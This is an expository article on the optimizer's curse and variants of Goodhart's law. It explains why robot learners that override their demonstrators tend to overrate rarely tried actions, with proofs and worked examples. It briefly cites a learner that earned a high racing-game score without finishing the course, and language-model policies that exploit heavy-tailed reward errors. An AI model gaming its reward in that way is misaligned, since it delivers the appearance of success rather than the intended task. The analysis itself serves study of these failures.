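# The optimizer's curse and why a learner's overrides concentrate on novel actions

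## How a learner comes to override its demonstrator

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect that arises when someone estimates the worth of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is too high, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. The effect matters particularly for machine-learning systems, called learners, that start from recordings of how a person or an existing control program, called the demonstrator, performed a task. Besides copying the demonstrator, many learners estimate how good each available action is, and sooner or later they rate some other action above the one the demonstrator took. A learner overrides its demonstrator when it takes the other action because of that higher estimate. Some overrides are improvements. The mistaken ones tend to involve actions that the demonstrator rarely or never took, partly because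 of how the learner compares actions and which recordings it has.

### The override rule

A recorded demonstration is a list of steps, each containing the situation $s$ (for a robot arm, the positions of the arm and of the objects on the table), the action $a$, a reward $r$ that scores the immediate outcome, and the situation that followed. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations. The true value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and then following a stated policy, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Nobody observes $Q$ directly, so the learner uses an estimate, $\hat Q(s,a)$, whose error is $\hat Q(s,a) - Q(s,a)$. In a small task, a table can hold one estimate for each pair of situation and action. In robotics, the estimates usually come from a neural network called the critic, which takes a situation and an action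 as input and outputs the estimate.

Let $a_D$ be the demonstrated action. The learner overrides when

$$\max_{a \neq a_D} \hat Q(s,a) \;>\; \hat Q(s,a_D).$$

The apparent gain from an override is the learner's estimate of the chosen action's value minus its estimate of the value of the demonstrator's action, $a_D$. The override is wrongful if the chosen action's true value is below that of $a_D$. Suppose a robot arm has to lift a block, and a grasp from the side succeeds 80% of the time while a grasp from above succeeds 60%. If the learner estimates 78% for the side and 85% for above, it overrides a demonstrator who grasps from the side. The apparent gain is 7 percentage points, but the true success rate falls by 20.

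If the values were exact, there would be little to worry about. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) analyses a close relative of the rule, in which a learner holds several ready-made policies and in each situation follows whichever has the highest value there. This "max-following" policy competes with the best single policy in the set and can be better by an arbitrarily large margin. The guarantee fails when the values are approximate. The paper constructs a case in which small estimation errors stop a learner from finding the max-following policy, and the total reward can end up much lower. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) starts from the same idealised rule but replaces it with one that looks a step ahead and takes the action with the largest advantage over the best available policy's value. The new rule makes better use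 of the values but does not correct errors in them.

### Why anyone would let a learner depart

Demonstrators often perform their tasks poorly. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) recorded people steering a simulated robot arm in virtual reality. In one task, which required sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. In another, stacking six blocks, the team discarded more than half of its recordings because the person had knocked the tower over when releasing a block. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) reports similar figures for tasks in which several simulated robots cooperate. The expert on one task was a hand-written controller that delivered a package in 28% of episodes. On another, it was a trained policy that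 lifted a package to its goal in 37% of episodes. On a third, a human demonstrator reached the goal in 13 of 24 episodes.

A learner that only copies its demonstrator can at best match it, and generally does somewhat worse. The usual method, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded situation, regardless of the outcome. On the lifting task, the cloned policy of Zhang and colleagues succeeded in 29% of episodes. Adding rewards does not remove this limit if the learner is still trained to imitate the demonstrations. As Nair and colleagues point out, a constant imitation term keeps pulling the learner back toward the demonstrations, and an earlier method called DQfD, which pushes the estimated value of the demonstrator's action above that of every alternative, can make it impossible to surpass the demonstrator.

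Learners that are allowed to depart from their demonstrator can outperform it, but not on every task. Zhang and colleagues' system reached 42% on the lifting task, against its demonstrator's 37%. It also beat the demonstrator on a second task but did worse on the other two. In experiments by Nair and colleagues, a learner that was allowed to depart stacked three blocks in 99% of attempts, while a cloned policy did so in 1%. These figures compare the learner with a clone rather than with the human demonstrator, and the difference reflects the whole training method, of which the freedom to depart was one part.

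### Three algorithms

The selection rule of Nair and colleagues, known as the Q-filter, works by switching imitation off. Their learner is a neural network $\pi$ that outputs an action for each situation. Training pulls it in two directions at once: toward actions that the critic scores highly, and toward the recorded demonstrations. The second pull comes from minimising the loss

$$L_{BC}=\sum_{i=1}^{N_D}\lVert \pi(s_i)-a_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[\hat Q(s_i,a_i)>\hat Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big],$$

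where $(s_i,a_i)$ are $N_D$ recorded situations and actions. The squared distance measures how far the learner's action lies from the demonstrator's. The bracketed indicator equals 1 when the critic scores the demonstrator's action higher, and 0 otherwise. Wherever it is 0, imitation stops at that situation and only the pull of the critic is left. The filter sped up learning when the task was to stack three blocks, and its effect on longer stacking tasks was mixed. It is a yes-or-no decision on two single numbers, a weakness that led Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, to weight imitation by confidence instead.

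Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, moved the comparison from training into action. They first train a cloned policy on the demonstrations and freeze it. From then on, in every situation, the cloned policy proposes an action $a^{IL}$, the learner's own policy proposes another, $a^{RL}$, and the robot executes

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in\{a^{IL},\,a^{RL}\}}\hat Q(s,a).$$

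The same choice enters the critic's training. A critic of this type learns by bootstrapping, which means that it computes the value of one step partly from its own estimate for the next. Here the training target is

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\in\{a'^{IL},\,a'^{RL}\}}\hat Q(s',a'),$$

with $s'$ the next situation and the two candidates proposed there. The critic therefore estimates the value of a policy that will go on picking the higher-scored proposal at every later step. On a real arm that had to hang a cloth on a hook, the method beat the cloned policy by 20 percentage points over 20 trials. In a block-lifting test that started with the block only partly in the camera's view, a case missing from the demonstrations, the cloned policy never succeeded and the learner succeeded 95% of the time. (Here the "demonstrated" action is itself a prediction: in a situation that no demonstration contains, the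 clone has to guess what the demonstrator would have done.)

Zhang and colleagues combine the two ideas in a learner for teams of robots. For each robot separately, the learner uses its critics' scores to choose between the cloned policy's action and the learned policy's. A softened Q-filter also pulls each learned policy toward its clone to the degree that the critics score the clone's action higher.

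Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, address robots that a person watches and corrects during training. The store of records mixes demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. For a stored situation the algorithm compares the current policy's action $a_\pi$ with a recorded action $a_b$ and trains the policy to imitate the winner:

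$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in\{a_\pi,\,a_b\}}\hat Q(s,a),\qquad L_\pi=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\pi(s)-a^{*}\rVert^2 .$$

When the critic scores $a_\pi$ above the recorded action, the policy imitates itself, so the loss is zero and the policy does not change. This is nearly the Q-filter, except that it uses every kind of recorded action, not just demonstrations, and has no separate term pushing the policy toward highly scored actions. The critic differs more. Instead of bootstrapping, it learns to predict the total reward that actually followed each recorded sequence of actions, so its estimates reflect the mixture of human and robot behaviour in the store. On a real USB-insertion task, the method reached 99% success in 30 minutes of training, while an established system took about five hours to reach 100%. Wang and Wang acknowledge that noisy early estimates can cause the method to select the wrong action.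 They plan to measure how often the policy's own action beats the recorded one, which would be the override rate, but do not report it.

Each of these algorithms compares only two actions, whereas the general rule takes the maximum over all alternatives. In the first two, however, one of those actions already results from a search through very many. A robot's action is a list of continuous quantities, so no program can score every possibility, and a trained policy stands in for an exhaustive search. Nair's learner and Hu's both carry out this search by repeatedly adjusting their policies toward actions the critic scores higher. Wang and Wang deliberately avoid this, on the grounds that unrestricted maximisation leaves the region where the critic is reliable. Their policy can still propose an action that nobody has recorded.

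### Why the records are lopsided

Coverage is how well the records represent the actions under comparison. Demonstrations tend to give poor coverage, and a good demonstrator gives worse coverage than a clumsy one. Someone who knows how to lift the block grasps it from the side nearly every time, so a hundred recordings hold a great deal of evidence about the side grasp and next to none about anything else. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for testing learners that work from fixed records, lists human demonstrations, hand-written controllers, and deterministic policies in general as the usual sources of such narrow data. A deterministic policy is the extreme case. It always takes the same action in the same situation, so its records contain no trials of any alternative. *D4RL* also includes recordings of people operating a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees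 of freedom, and the 25 recordings for each task leave out nearly all of what the hand could do at any moment.

Longer recordings from the same demonstrator do not fix this. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave a learner one million steps recorded from a single expert policy on a simulated hopping robot. The learner soon began to take actions that the expert did not take, because its estimates for them were optimistic, and it failed to learn the task.

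Curating the demonstrations can make this problem worse. Nair and colleagues discarded the stacking demonstrations that ended in a collapsed tower, which removed bad examples for imitation but also much of the evidence that certain ways of releasing a block bring the tower down. A critic trained only on the remaining recordings has less data from which to learn to score those releases low.

An action counts as novel in a given situation when it has few or no recorded trials there. For example, a grasp from above may be routine for a tall object but novel for a flat one.

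### Few trials and no trials

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) write $N_{\mathcal D}(x,a)$ for the number of times the dataset $\mathcal D$ contains action $a$ in situation $x$. They estimate the pair's immediate reward as the mean of its recorded rewards, and treat pairs whose count is below a threshold as rarely seen. The threshold is a matter of judgement, and they set it by hand because an earlier guarantee that derives the margin of error from the dataset gave a bound that guaranteed nothing in any of their experiments.

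When an action has been tried only a few times, the learner can estimate its success rate from those trials, but the estimate is noisy. Suppose the records contain two attempts at the grasp from above, whose true success rate is 60%. Both attempts succeed with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, and the learner then estimates a success rate of 100%. So in about a third of such datasets it will override a side grasp that works 80% of the time. The average result of the trials has an expected error of zero before any selection, but not once the learner picks the highest of several averages. The error shrinks as trials accumulate, and we can judge its likely size from the number of trials.

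An action that has never been tried has no average, so its estimate must come from somewhere else. In a table, it comes from the starting value the programmer chose. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if a state-action pair never occurs in the data, training leaves its entry at that value. How the untried action ranks against recorded ones then depends on how the task counts rewards, even though there is no evidence about the action itself. In their puck-sliding task, Nair and colleagues apply a penalty of 1 for every step on which the puck is away from its target. In a table that starts at zero, an untried action would then outrank every recorded action that had incurred a penalty. Hu and colleagues instead give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the same starting value would put the untried action at or below every recorded action.

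A neural network estimates the value of the untried grasp from what it has learned about other grasps and other objects. Fujimoto and colleagues note that this estimate can be arbitrarily bad without enough similar data. The error need not average out to zero, and more recordings of the side grasp may not change it. The same error can also affect many situations at once because, as Hu and colleagues remark, changing a network's value for one situation and action is likely to change its values for many related ones. A noisy average for one grasp of one block affects only that case, whereas a network that wrongly generalises in favour of grasps from above could recommend them for every block on the table.

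How long either kind of error lasts depends on whether the learner can act while it learns, as it can in all three algorithms above. If the learner's estimate for an action is too high, it tries the action and the outcome corrects the estimate. An estimate that is too low can last longer. Hu and colleagues describe a table in which the best action starts with a lower value than the cloned one. Their rule never executes the best action, so its value never changes. To get around this, they offer a variant that sometimes picks the lower-scored proposal. A learner confined to a fixed set of records can't try new actions, so if it overrates an untried action, the estimate stays too high.

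## Why the option with the highest estimate is overrated

In the earlier example, the grasp from above has two recorded attempts and a true success rate of 60%. Both attempts succeed in 36% of possible datasets, one succeeds in 48%, and neither succeeds in 16%. The learner therefore estimates 100%, 50% or 0%, and across these datasets its estimates average exactly 60%. Suppose the side grasp has so many recordings that the learner knows its success rate is 80%. The learner will then prefer the grasp from above only when it estimates 100% for it, which is 40 points too high. The low estimates that balanced the average all occur in datasets where the learner stays with the demonstrator.

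Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it is general. They were writing about decision analysis, in which consultants estimate the value of each investment open to a company and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A company that takes these estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed on average.

Earlier work had described the effect under other names. Smith and Winkler cite a 1971 article on competitive bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, published in a petroleum journal. The highest bidder for an oil field has probably overestimated how much oil it holds, which economists call the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler also credit Harrison and March, who in 1984 called the difference between a decision's result and its estimate "postdecision surprise".

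### The theorem and its proof

Let a situation offer $n$ actions with true values $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$ and estimates $\hat Q_1,\dots,\hat Q_n$. Assume that each estimate is unbiased, so that for any fixed true values the expected value of $\hat Q_i$ is $Q_i$. Write $i^*$ for the action with the highest estimate and $j$ for the action with the highest true value. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{i^*}-\hat Q_{i^*}\big]\;\le\;0 .$$

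The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out step by step, needs one chain of inequalities:

$$Q_{i^*}-\hat Q_{i^*}\;\le\;Q_j-\hat Q_{i^*}\;\le\;Q_j-\hat Q_j .$$

The left inequality holds because no action has a higher true value than $j$. The right one holds because no action has a higher estimate than $i^*$, so replacing $\hat Q_{i^*}$ with $\hat Q_j$ subtracts the same amount or less. The learner does not know which action $j$ is, but $j$ depends only on the true values. Its estimate $\hat Q_j$ was therefore not selected for being high, and $Q_j-\hat Q_j$ has an expected value of zero. The expected value of the left-hand side is therefore at most zero.

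The proof requires unbiased estimates, but their errors need not be normally distributed, equal in size, or independent. Averages of recorded trials are unbiased, whereas a neural network's estimate for an untried action may be biased.

Rearranging the same terms splits the expected overestimate into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_{i^*}-Q_{i^*}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_{i^*}-\hat Q_j\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[Q_j-Q_{i^*}\big].$$

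The last term is the true value that the learner gives up by not taking the best action. The term before it is the margin by which the chosen action's estimate exceeds the best action's estimate. Neither can be negative, and any chance of choosing a worse action makes the total positive. In the grasping example, the learner chooses wrongly in 36% of datasets. Each time, it gives up 20 points of true success, and the chosen action's estimate exceeds the side grasp's by 20 points. Each term therefore averages 7.2 points, and the expected overestimate is 14.4 points.

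Being disappointed by an option is different from choosing badly, although on average the loss from choosing badly never exceeds the disappointment. Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse*, arguing that the optimizer need not be making bad decisions, but that a naive estimate of their value will be too high. If all the options are equally good, for example, no choice can be a mistake, but the estimate of the chosen one is still too high.

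### How large the overestimate is

In Smith and Winkler's basic example, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest estimate is above zero unless all three are below it, which happens one time in eight. In general, if a single estimate is at most $v$ with probability $F(v)$, the highest of $n$ independent estimates is at most $v$ with probability $F(v)^n$, since all of them have to be. The highest of the three normal draws is 0.85 on average. This overestimate scales with the standard error, so if a learner estimates the success rates of three equally good grasps with a standard error of 10 percentage points, it should expect to overrate the one it picks by 8.5 points.

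The overestimate grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. When the options are equally good, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Russell and Norvig, who put it at around two standard deviations for 30 options.

Equal true values are the least favourable case, because even perfect estimates would be the same for every option. Smith and Winkler therefore also simulated true values of $-\Delta$, $0$ and $+\Delta$, with the same errors as before. A fault in the simulation made their published figures for this case wrong. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the right figures, which are larger and fall more slowly as $\Delta$ increases.

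| Separation $\Delta$ | Expected overestimate, as printed in 2006 | Expected overestimate, corrected in 2007 | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The old figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim's 2019 notes reproduce them. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the corrected figure leaves almost two thirds of the problem, whereas the printed figure suggested that such a clear difference nearly removes it. In that case the learner chooses wrongly 27% of the time and each wrong choice loses at least 1, so the average loss is at least 0.27 and, by the decomposition above, at most 0.54.

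A robot arm's options are closer to the bad end of this table, because there are very many of them and two grasps that differ by a millimetre have nearly the same true value. Even algorithms that compare only two proposals, such as those of Nair and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues, take one of them from a policy that training has already pushed toward high estimates. But the critic's errors for neighbouring grasps will be similar, so a thousand neighbouring grasps count as fewer than a thousand independent draws.

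Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of such correlation with two equally good options. The analyst rates each one either too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option is overrated on average by half the fixed amount. If the errors always go in the same direction, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. If they always go in opposite directions, one estimate is always too high and the analyst always picks it. Smith and Winkler expect positive correlation to be usual, because estimates for different options often share an input. For instance, every plan for developing an oil field depends on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

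### The apparent gain of an override

A learner with a demonstrator has the demonstrated action as its default, the action it would take if it made no estimates. Smith and Winkler use "value added" for the estimated value of the recommended option minus that of the default the client would have chosen without the analysis. An override's apparent gain is the same kind of difference, between the estimated values of the learner's preferred action and the demonstrated one.

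Subtracting the default does not remove the overestimate. Since nobody chose the demonstrated action $D$ for its high estimate, its estimate has an expected error of zero, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q_{i^*}-\hat Q_D)-(Q_{i^*}-Q_D)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_{i^*}-Q_{i^*}\big]\ge 0 .$$

In the grasping example, the learner estimates a gain of 20 points in 36% of datasets and no gain in the rest. Its average estimated gain is therefore 7.2 points, but it actually loses 7.2 points on average.

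This average includes the occasions on which the learner keeps the demonstrated action. Among the overrides alone, the demonstrated action's estimate is also biased. It is too low on average, because underestimating that action makes an override more likely. Suppose there is one alternative, equal in true value to the demonstrated action, and both estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation one. The learner overrides half the time, and the average apparent gain when it does is 1.13. Half of that gain comes from overestimating the alternative and half from underestimating the demonstrated action.

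If the alternative is instead worse by one standard deviation, the learner still overrides in 24% of cases. The apparent gain in those cases averages 0.83, but the true result is a loss of 1. The two averages, 1.13 and 0.83, are not far apart, although the first kind of override is harmless and the second is always wrongful. A positive apparent gain is therefore weak evidence of a real one unless we also know how large the errors are. In any wrongful override, the learner must have overestimated the gain, since it overrides only when the apparent gain is positive.

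Each action's estimation error has a part shared by all actions in the situation and a part of its own. The shared part cancels when the learner subtracts one estimate from the other. If a learner misjudges a block's weight and overrates every way of lifting it by 20 points, its forecast of success will be badly wrong, but that error won't cause wrongful overrides. An error that affects only the grasp from above may cause one. A critic's average accuracy over whole situations is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its overrides, which depends on how well it estimates the difference between two actions in the same situation.

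The error persists when averaged over many such choices because the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high each time. Gelman describes a decision tree in which chance first determines which of several situations arises, and the decision maker then takes whichever of two options has the higher estimated payoff. Averaging those higher estimates over all the situations gives a value for the whole tree that is systematically too high. For the same reason, a learner that adds up the apparent gains from ten thousand overrides would overstate its improvement over the demonstrator.

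### Regressional Goodhart

Smith and Winkler's theorem holds the true values fixed and describes what happens over repeated estimates. A learner usually faces the opposite problem of inferring the true value from a single estimate. Work on Goodhart's law addresses this problem. The law comes from a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, but it is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it. The simplest is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal.

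Their model is $M=G+N$, where $M$ is the proxy, $G$ the true value, and $N$ normal noise. To calculate the size of the effect, we have to add an assumption about the options themselves. Let their true values be normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_G^2$, and let the noise be independent of them, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_N^2$. The covariance of $G$ and $M$ is then $\sigma_G^2$, because the noise contributes nothing to it, and the variance of $M$ is $\sigma_G^2+\sigma_N^2$. For normal variables, the expected value of one given the other follows a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance:

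$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]=m+\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_N^2}\,(M-m).$$

The expected true value thus lies closer to the mean than the proxy does. If the true values and the errors have equal variance, it lies halfway between the mean and the proxy, because when two quantities with the same distribution add up to a given total, the expected value of each is half that total. Suppose the grasps available for a block have true success rates averaging 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the estimates have a standard error of 10 points. (Success rates can't be exactly normal, but the approximation is good enough here.) A grasp with an estimate of 85% is 25 points above the average. On average, 12.5 of those points are real, so its expected true rate is 72.5%.

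In this model, choosing the highest estimate is still worthwhile. Let true values and errors both have mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of three estimates averages 1.20, of which 0.60 is true value and 0.60 error. With ten options the highest estimate averages 2.18, split into 1.09 and 1.09. Someone who knew the true values could get 1.54 from those ten options, so the noise costs the learner about 30% of the attainable gain. More options make the overestimate larger and the choice better at the same time. Nor does the pull toward the mean change the ranking, as long as all the estimates are equally noisy, because it moves every estimate by the same fraction. (It can change the ranking when some are noisier than others, which is the usual position of an action with few trials.)

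Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the top end. The measure does diverge, but someone who knows the variances can correct the overestimate with the formula above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat ("just use Bayes!"), though knowing the variances is the difficult part.

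The pull toward the mean also depends on whether the error is related to the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that it is not. For jointly normal variables with mean zero, with $c$ as the covariance of true value and error, they find that the expected true value of options whose proxy exceeds a high threshold $t$ approaches

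$$\frac{\sigma_G^2+c}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_N^2+2c}\;t ,$$

provided the true values vary more than the errors. With $c=0$ this is the earlier ratio. A negative $c$ means that good options tend to get estimates that are too low and bad ones estimates that are too high. The overestimate at the top then shrinks, and it vanishes when $c=-\sigma_N^2$. Beyond that point it reverses, and the highest estimates are too low. An estimate that someone has already corrected with the formula above has exactly $c=-\sigma_N^2$. Such estimates are not unbiased in the theorem's sense, so the theorem does not apply to them.

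### Sampling error and flawed proxies

When the proxy is an unbiased estimate of the true value, the optimizer's curse and regressional Goodhart describe the same overestimate. The optimizer's curse holds however the true values are distributed, but it gives only an average over all choices. The Goodhart formula can give a figure for a particular estimate because it assumes a distribution for the true values.

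The accounts differ on where the noise comes from. In Smith and Winkler's, the true value is what the analysts would find with unlimited time and money, so the error comes from limited effort, and more effort reduces it. Averaging $k$ independent trials divides the error variance of a single trial by $k$. If the variance of the true values equals the error variance of a single trial, we should expect $k/(k+1)$ of an estimate's lead to be real: half after one trial, four fifths after four, and nine tenths after nine.

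A proxy can also differ from the goal in ways that more trials don't fix. Suppose the reward for lifting a block comes from a camera that checks the block's height, and some grasps crack the block. After a million trials the learner knows precisely how often each grasp passes the check, but its estimate still counts a lift that cracks the block as a success. If the gap between proxy and goal has variance $\sigma_B^2$ across actions and is independent of the true value, more data raises the real share only to $\sigma_G^2/(\sigma_G^2+\sigma_B^2)$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, cite a known case in which a learner trained on a racing video game earned a high score without completing the course.

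*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that this statistical effect, called regressional Goodhart, does not resemble what Goodhart's original law was about, and that a definition broad enough to include it becomes very broad. The objection is to the name and does not dispute the formula, but it is a fair warning against treating a noisy average and a badly chosen reward as the same problem, because collecting more trials helps only with the first.

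### When the error has a heavy tail

With normal noise, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value, though the expected value rises by less than the estimate. This depends on very large errors being very rare. Suppose one estimate in a hundred has a logging fault that adds up to 1,000 percentage points, regardless of the grasp. Among many grasps, the one with the highest estimate will almost certainly be the one with the largest fault. Its expected true success rate is close to the average for all the grasps, so choosing it is about as good as choosing at random.

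Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is probably because one of them is extreme. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus an independent error. If the error's tail is heavy (in a slightly stronger sense) and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, then as $t$ grows, the expected true value of options whose proxy exceeds $t$ approaches the average true value of all options. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If instead the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of those options grows without limit.

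When a learner's estimates have heavy-tailed errors, choosing the action with the highest estimate may do no better on average than choosing a candidate at random. If the demonstrator is competent, the average candidate is probably much worse than the demonstrated action, so a learner that overrides the demonstrator this way can do considerably worse than one that copies.

In some cases, further selection past a certain threshold neither helps nor hurts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give an example in which true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as success rates might be, and errors follow an exponential distribution. By their formula, the expected true value stays at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at about 0.66 if it is 0.5, however high the estimate. For power-law errors, which have heavier tails, they find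 that the correlation between proxy and true value can turn negative among the top options. They use this to set a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, taking less than the top 14% may already be counterproductive, and safely taking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Staying close to a starting policy on average does not necessarily help. Kwa and colleagues studied language models, which developers train to score highly on a learned reward while penalising divergence from the original model. They show that if rewards under the original model have a heavy tail, a new policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty. It produces outputs with a reward above $t$ with probability $c/t$, which adds roughly $c$ to the average even as $t$ grows and these outputs become rarer. The robot equivalent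 would be a learner that rarely departs from the demonstrator's actions, but does so exactly where the critic's errors are most extreme.

The evidence so far on whether real errors have heavy tails is fairly reassuring for the systems that Kwa and colleagues tested. They used two reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences, and one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the resulting distributions looked roughly normal, but the one from the larger reward model on random text was ambiguous. The test measured the tail of the reward, not the error, though a light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely. It also covered only models that score text, and critics that score a robot's movements could behave differently.

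The assumption that true value and error are independent is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems not to hold in practice. A reviewer of *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic*, a forum post that preceded the paper, called independence implausible, since the usual worry is that a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Majka and El-Mhamdi's later work shows that the outcome can be worse without independence. In their example, the true value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the true value is smallest. Selection then drives the true value toward zero, its minimum. With one choice of their parameters, options with a proxy above 20 have an expected true value of about 0.0025. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster in this example, because a large error then indicates a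 small true value even more reliably. They chose the dependence to produce this result, so the example shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

### Options unlike any on record

In all of these models, the rule connecting the proxy to the true value is the same for ordinary and extreme options. Manheim and Garrabrant call it extremal Goodhart when selection picks options outside the range where the proxy and the true value were observed together, and the old relationship no longer holds. This can happen because the learned relationship was too simple, though accurate enough within that range. It can also happen because the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

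The option with the highest estimate can be overrated even when the data contain no noise. Suppose that a robot moving boxes delivers $20x-x^2$ boxes an hour at speed setting $x$, because it drops more of them as it speeds up. The demonstrator used only settings 1, 2 and 3, which delivered 19, 36 and 51 boxes. A straight line fits these three results to within one box. A learner that uses this line and picks the highest estimate will choose the maximum setting of 20, where the line predicts 323 boxes an hour but the robot delivers none. The best setting is 10, which delivers 100 boxes an hour.

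*Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The demonstrator never used setting 2.5 either, but the line predicts 43.3 boxes there and the true figure is 43.75. A novel action, meaning one with no recorded trials, can therefore still have a good estimate if it lies between actions with recorded trials.

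The correction for regressional Goodhart would not help the learner at setting 20. If the learner estimated its noise from the recordings, it would find errors of less than one box against differences of 15 or more. It would conclude that its estimates were almost free of noise, so it would leave the prediction of 323 nearly unchanged. More recordings at settings 1 to 3 would only strengthen that conclusion.

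## Why wrongful overrides fall on rarely tried actions

In most of the examples so far, every estimate was equally noisy, but a demonstrator's records may cover hundreds of trials of one action and only one of another. A learner that compares the averages without accounting for the number of trials will make most of its mistakes on the actions with few trials, because the error of an average shrinks as trials accumulate. This result requires some conditions that real records do not always meet.

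### The probability of a wrongful override

Let the outcome of one trial vary around the action's true value with standard deviation $s$. The average of $n$ independent trials then has a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$. Suppose the learner knows the demonstrated action's value exactly, and one alternative is worse by $d$. The learner overrides if the alternative's average comes out more than $d$ too high. With normal errors, this happens with probability

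$$P(\text{wrongful override})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt n}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Only the ratio $z=d\sqrt n/s$ matters, which is the gap between the two actions measured in standard errors. When the learner does override, the alternative's average is too high by

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(-z)}$$

in expectation, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density.

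Take $s=1$, a demonstrated action worth 0 and an alternative worth −0.5. These values will serve for the rest of the section.

| Trials of the alternative | Probability of a wrongful override | Average overestimate, given an override | Average apparent gain, given an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 100 | under one in a million | 0.52 | 0.02 |

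As trials increase, the overestimate falls toward 0.5 rather than zero, because an error smaller than 0.5 would not have caused an override. The true loss is 0.5 in every row, but the apparent gain is about five times larger with one trial than with ten. The wrongful overrides with the largest apparent gains therefore tend to have the least evidence behind them.

The percentages depend on the gap. An alternative that is worse by only 0.05 still wins 31% of the time after a hundred trials, though each such mistake loses a tenth as much. The average loss per decision is $d\,\Phi(-d\sqrt n/s)$, which peaks at 0.17 standard errors when the gap is about 0.75 standard errors. So whatever the gap, the average loss per decision is at most 0.17 for an alternative with one trial and 0.017 for one with a hundred.

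The learner never knows the demonstrated action's value exactly, but this makes little difference if that action has been tried far more often than the alternative. With $n$ trials of the alternative and $m$ of the demonstrated action, the standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{1/n+1/m}$, which depends mostly on the smaller count. When $m = 100$, the override probability for a one-trial alternative is still 31%, and for a ten-trial alternative it rises from 5.7% to 6.6%.

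Success rates follow the formula less smoothly, because a small number of trials can produce only a few different averages. In the earlier example, the side grasp works 80% of the time and the grasp from above works 60%. The learner wrongly overrides in 60% of datasets with one trial from above, 36% with two, and 8% with five. With six trials the figure rises to 23%, because five successes in six beat the side grasp's rate, while four in five only tie with it. By ten trials the probability is below 5%.

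### From rare actions to few trials

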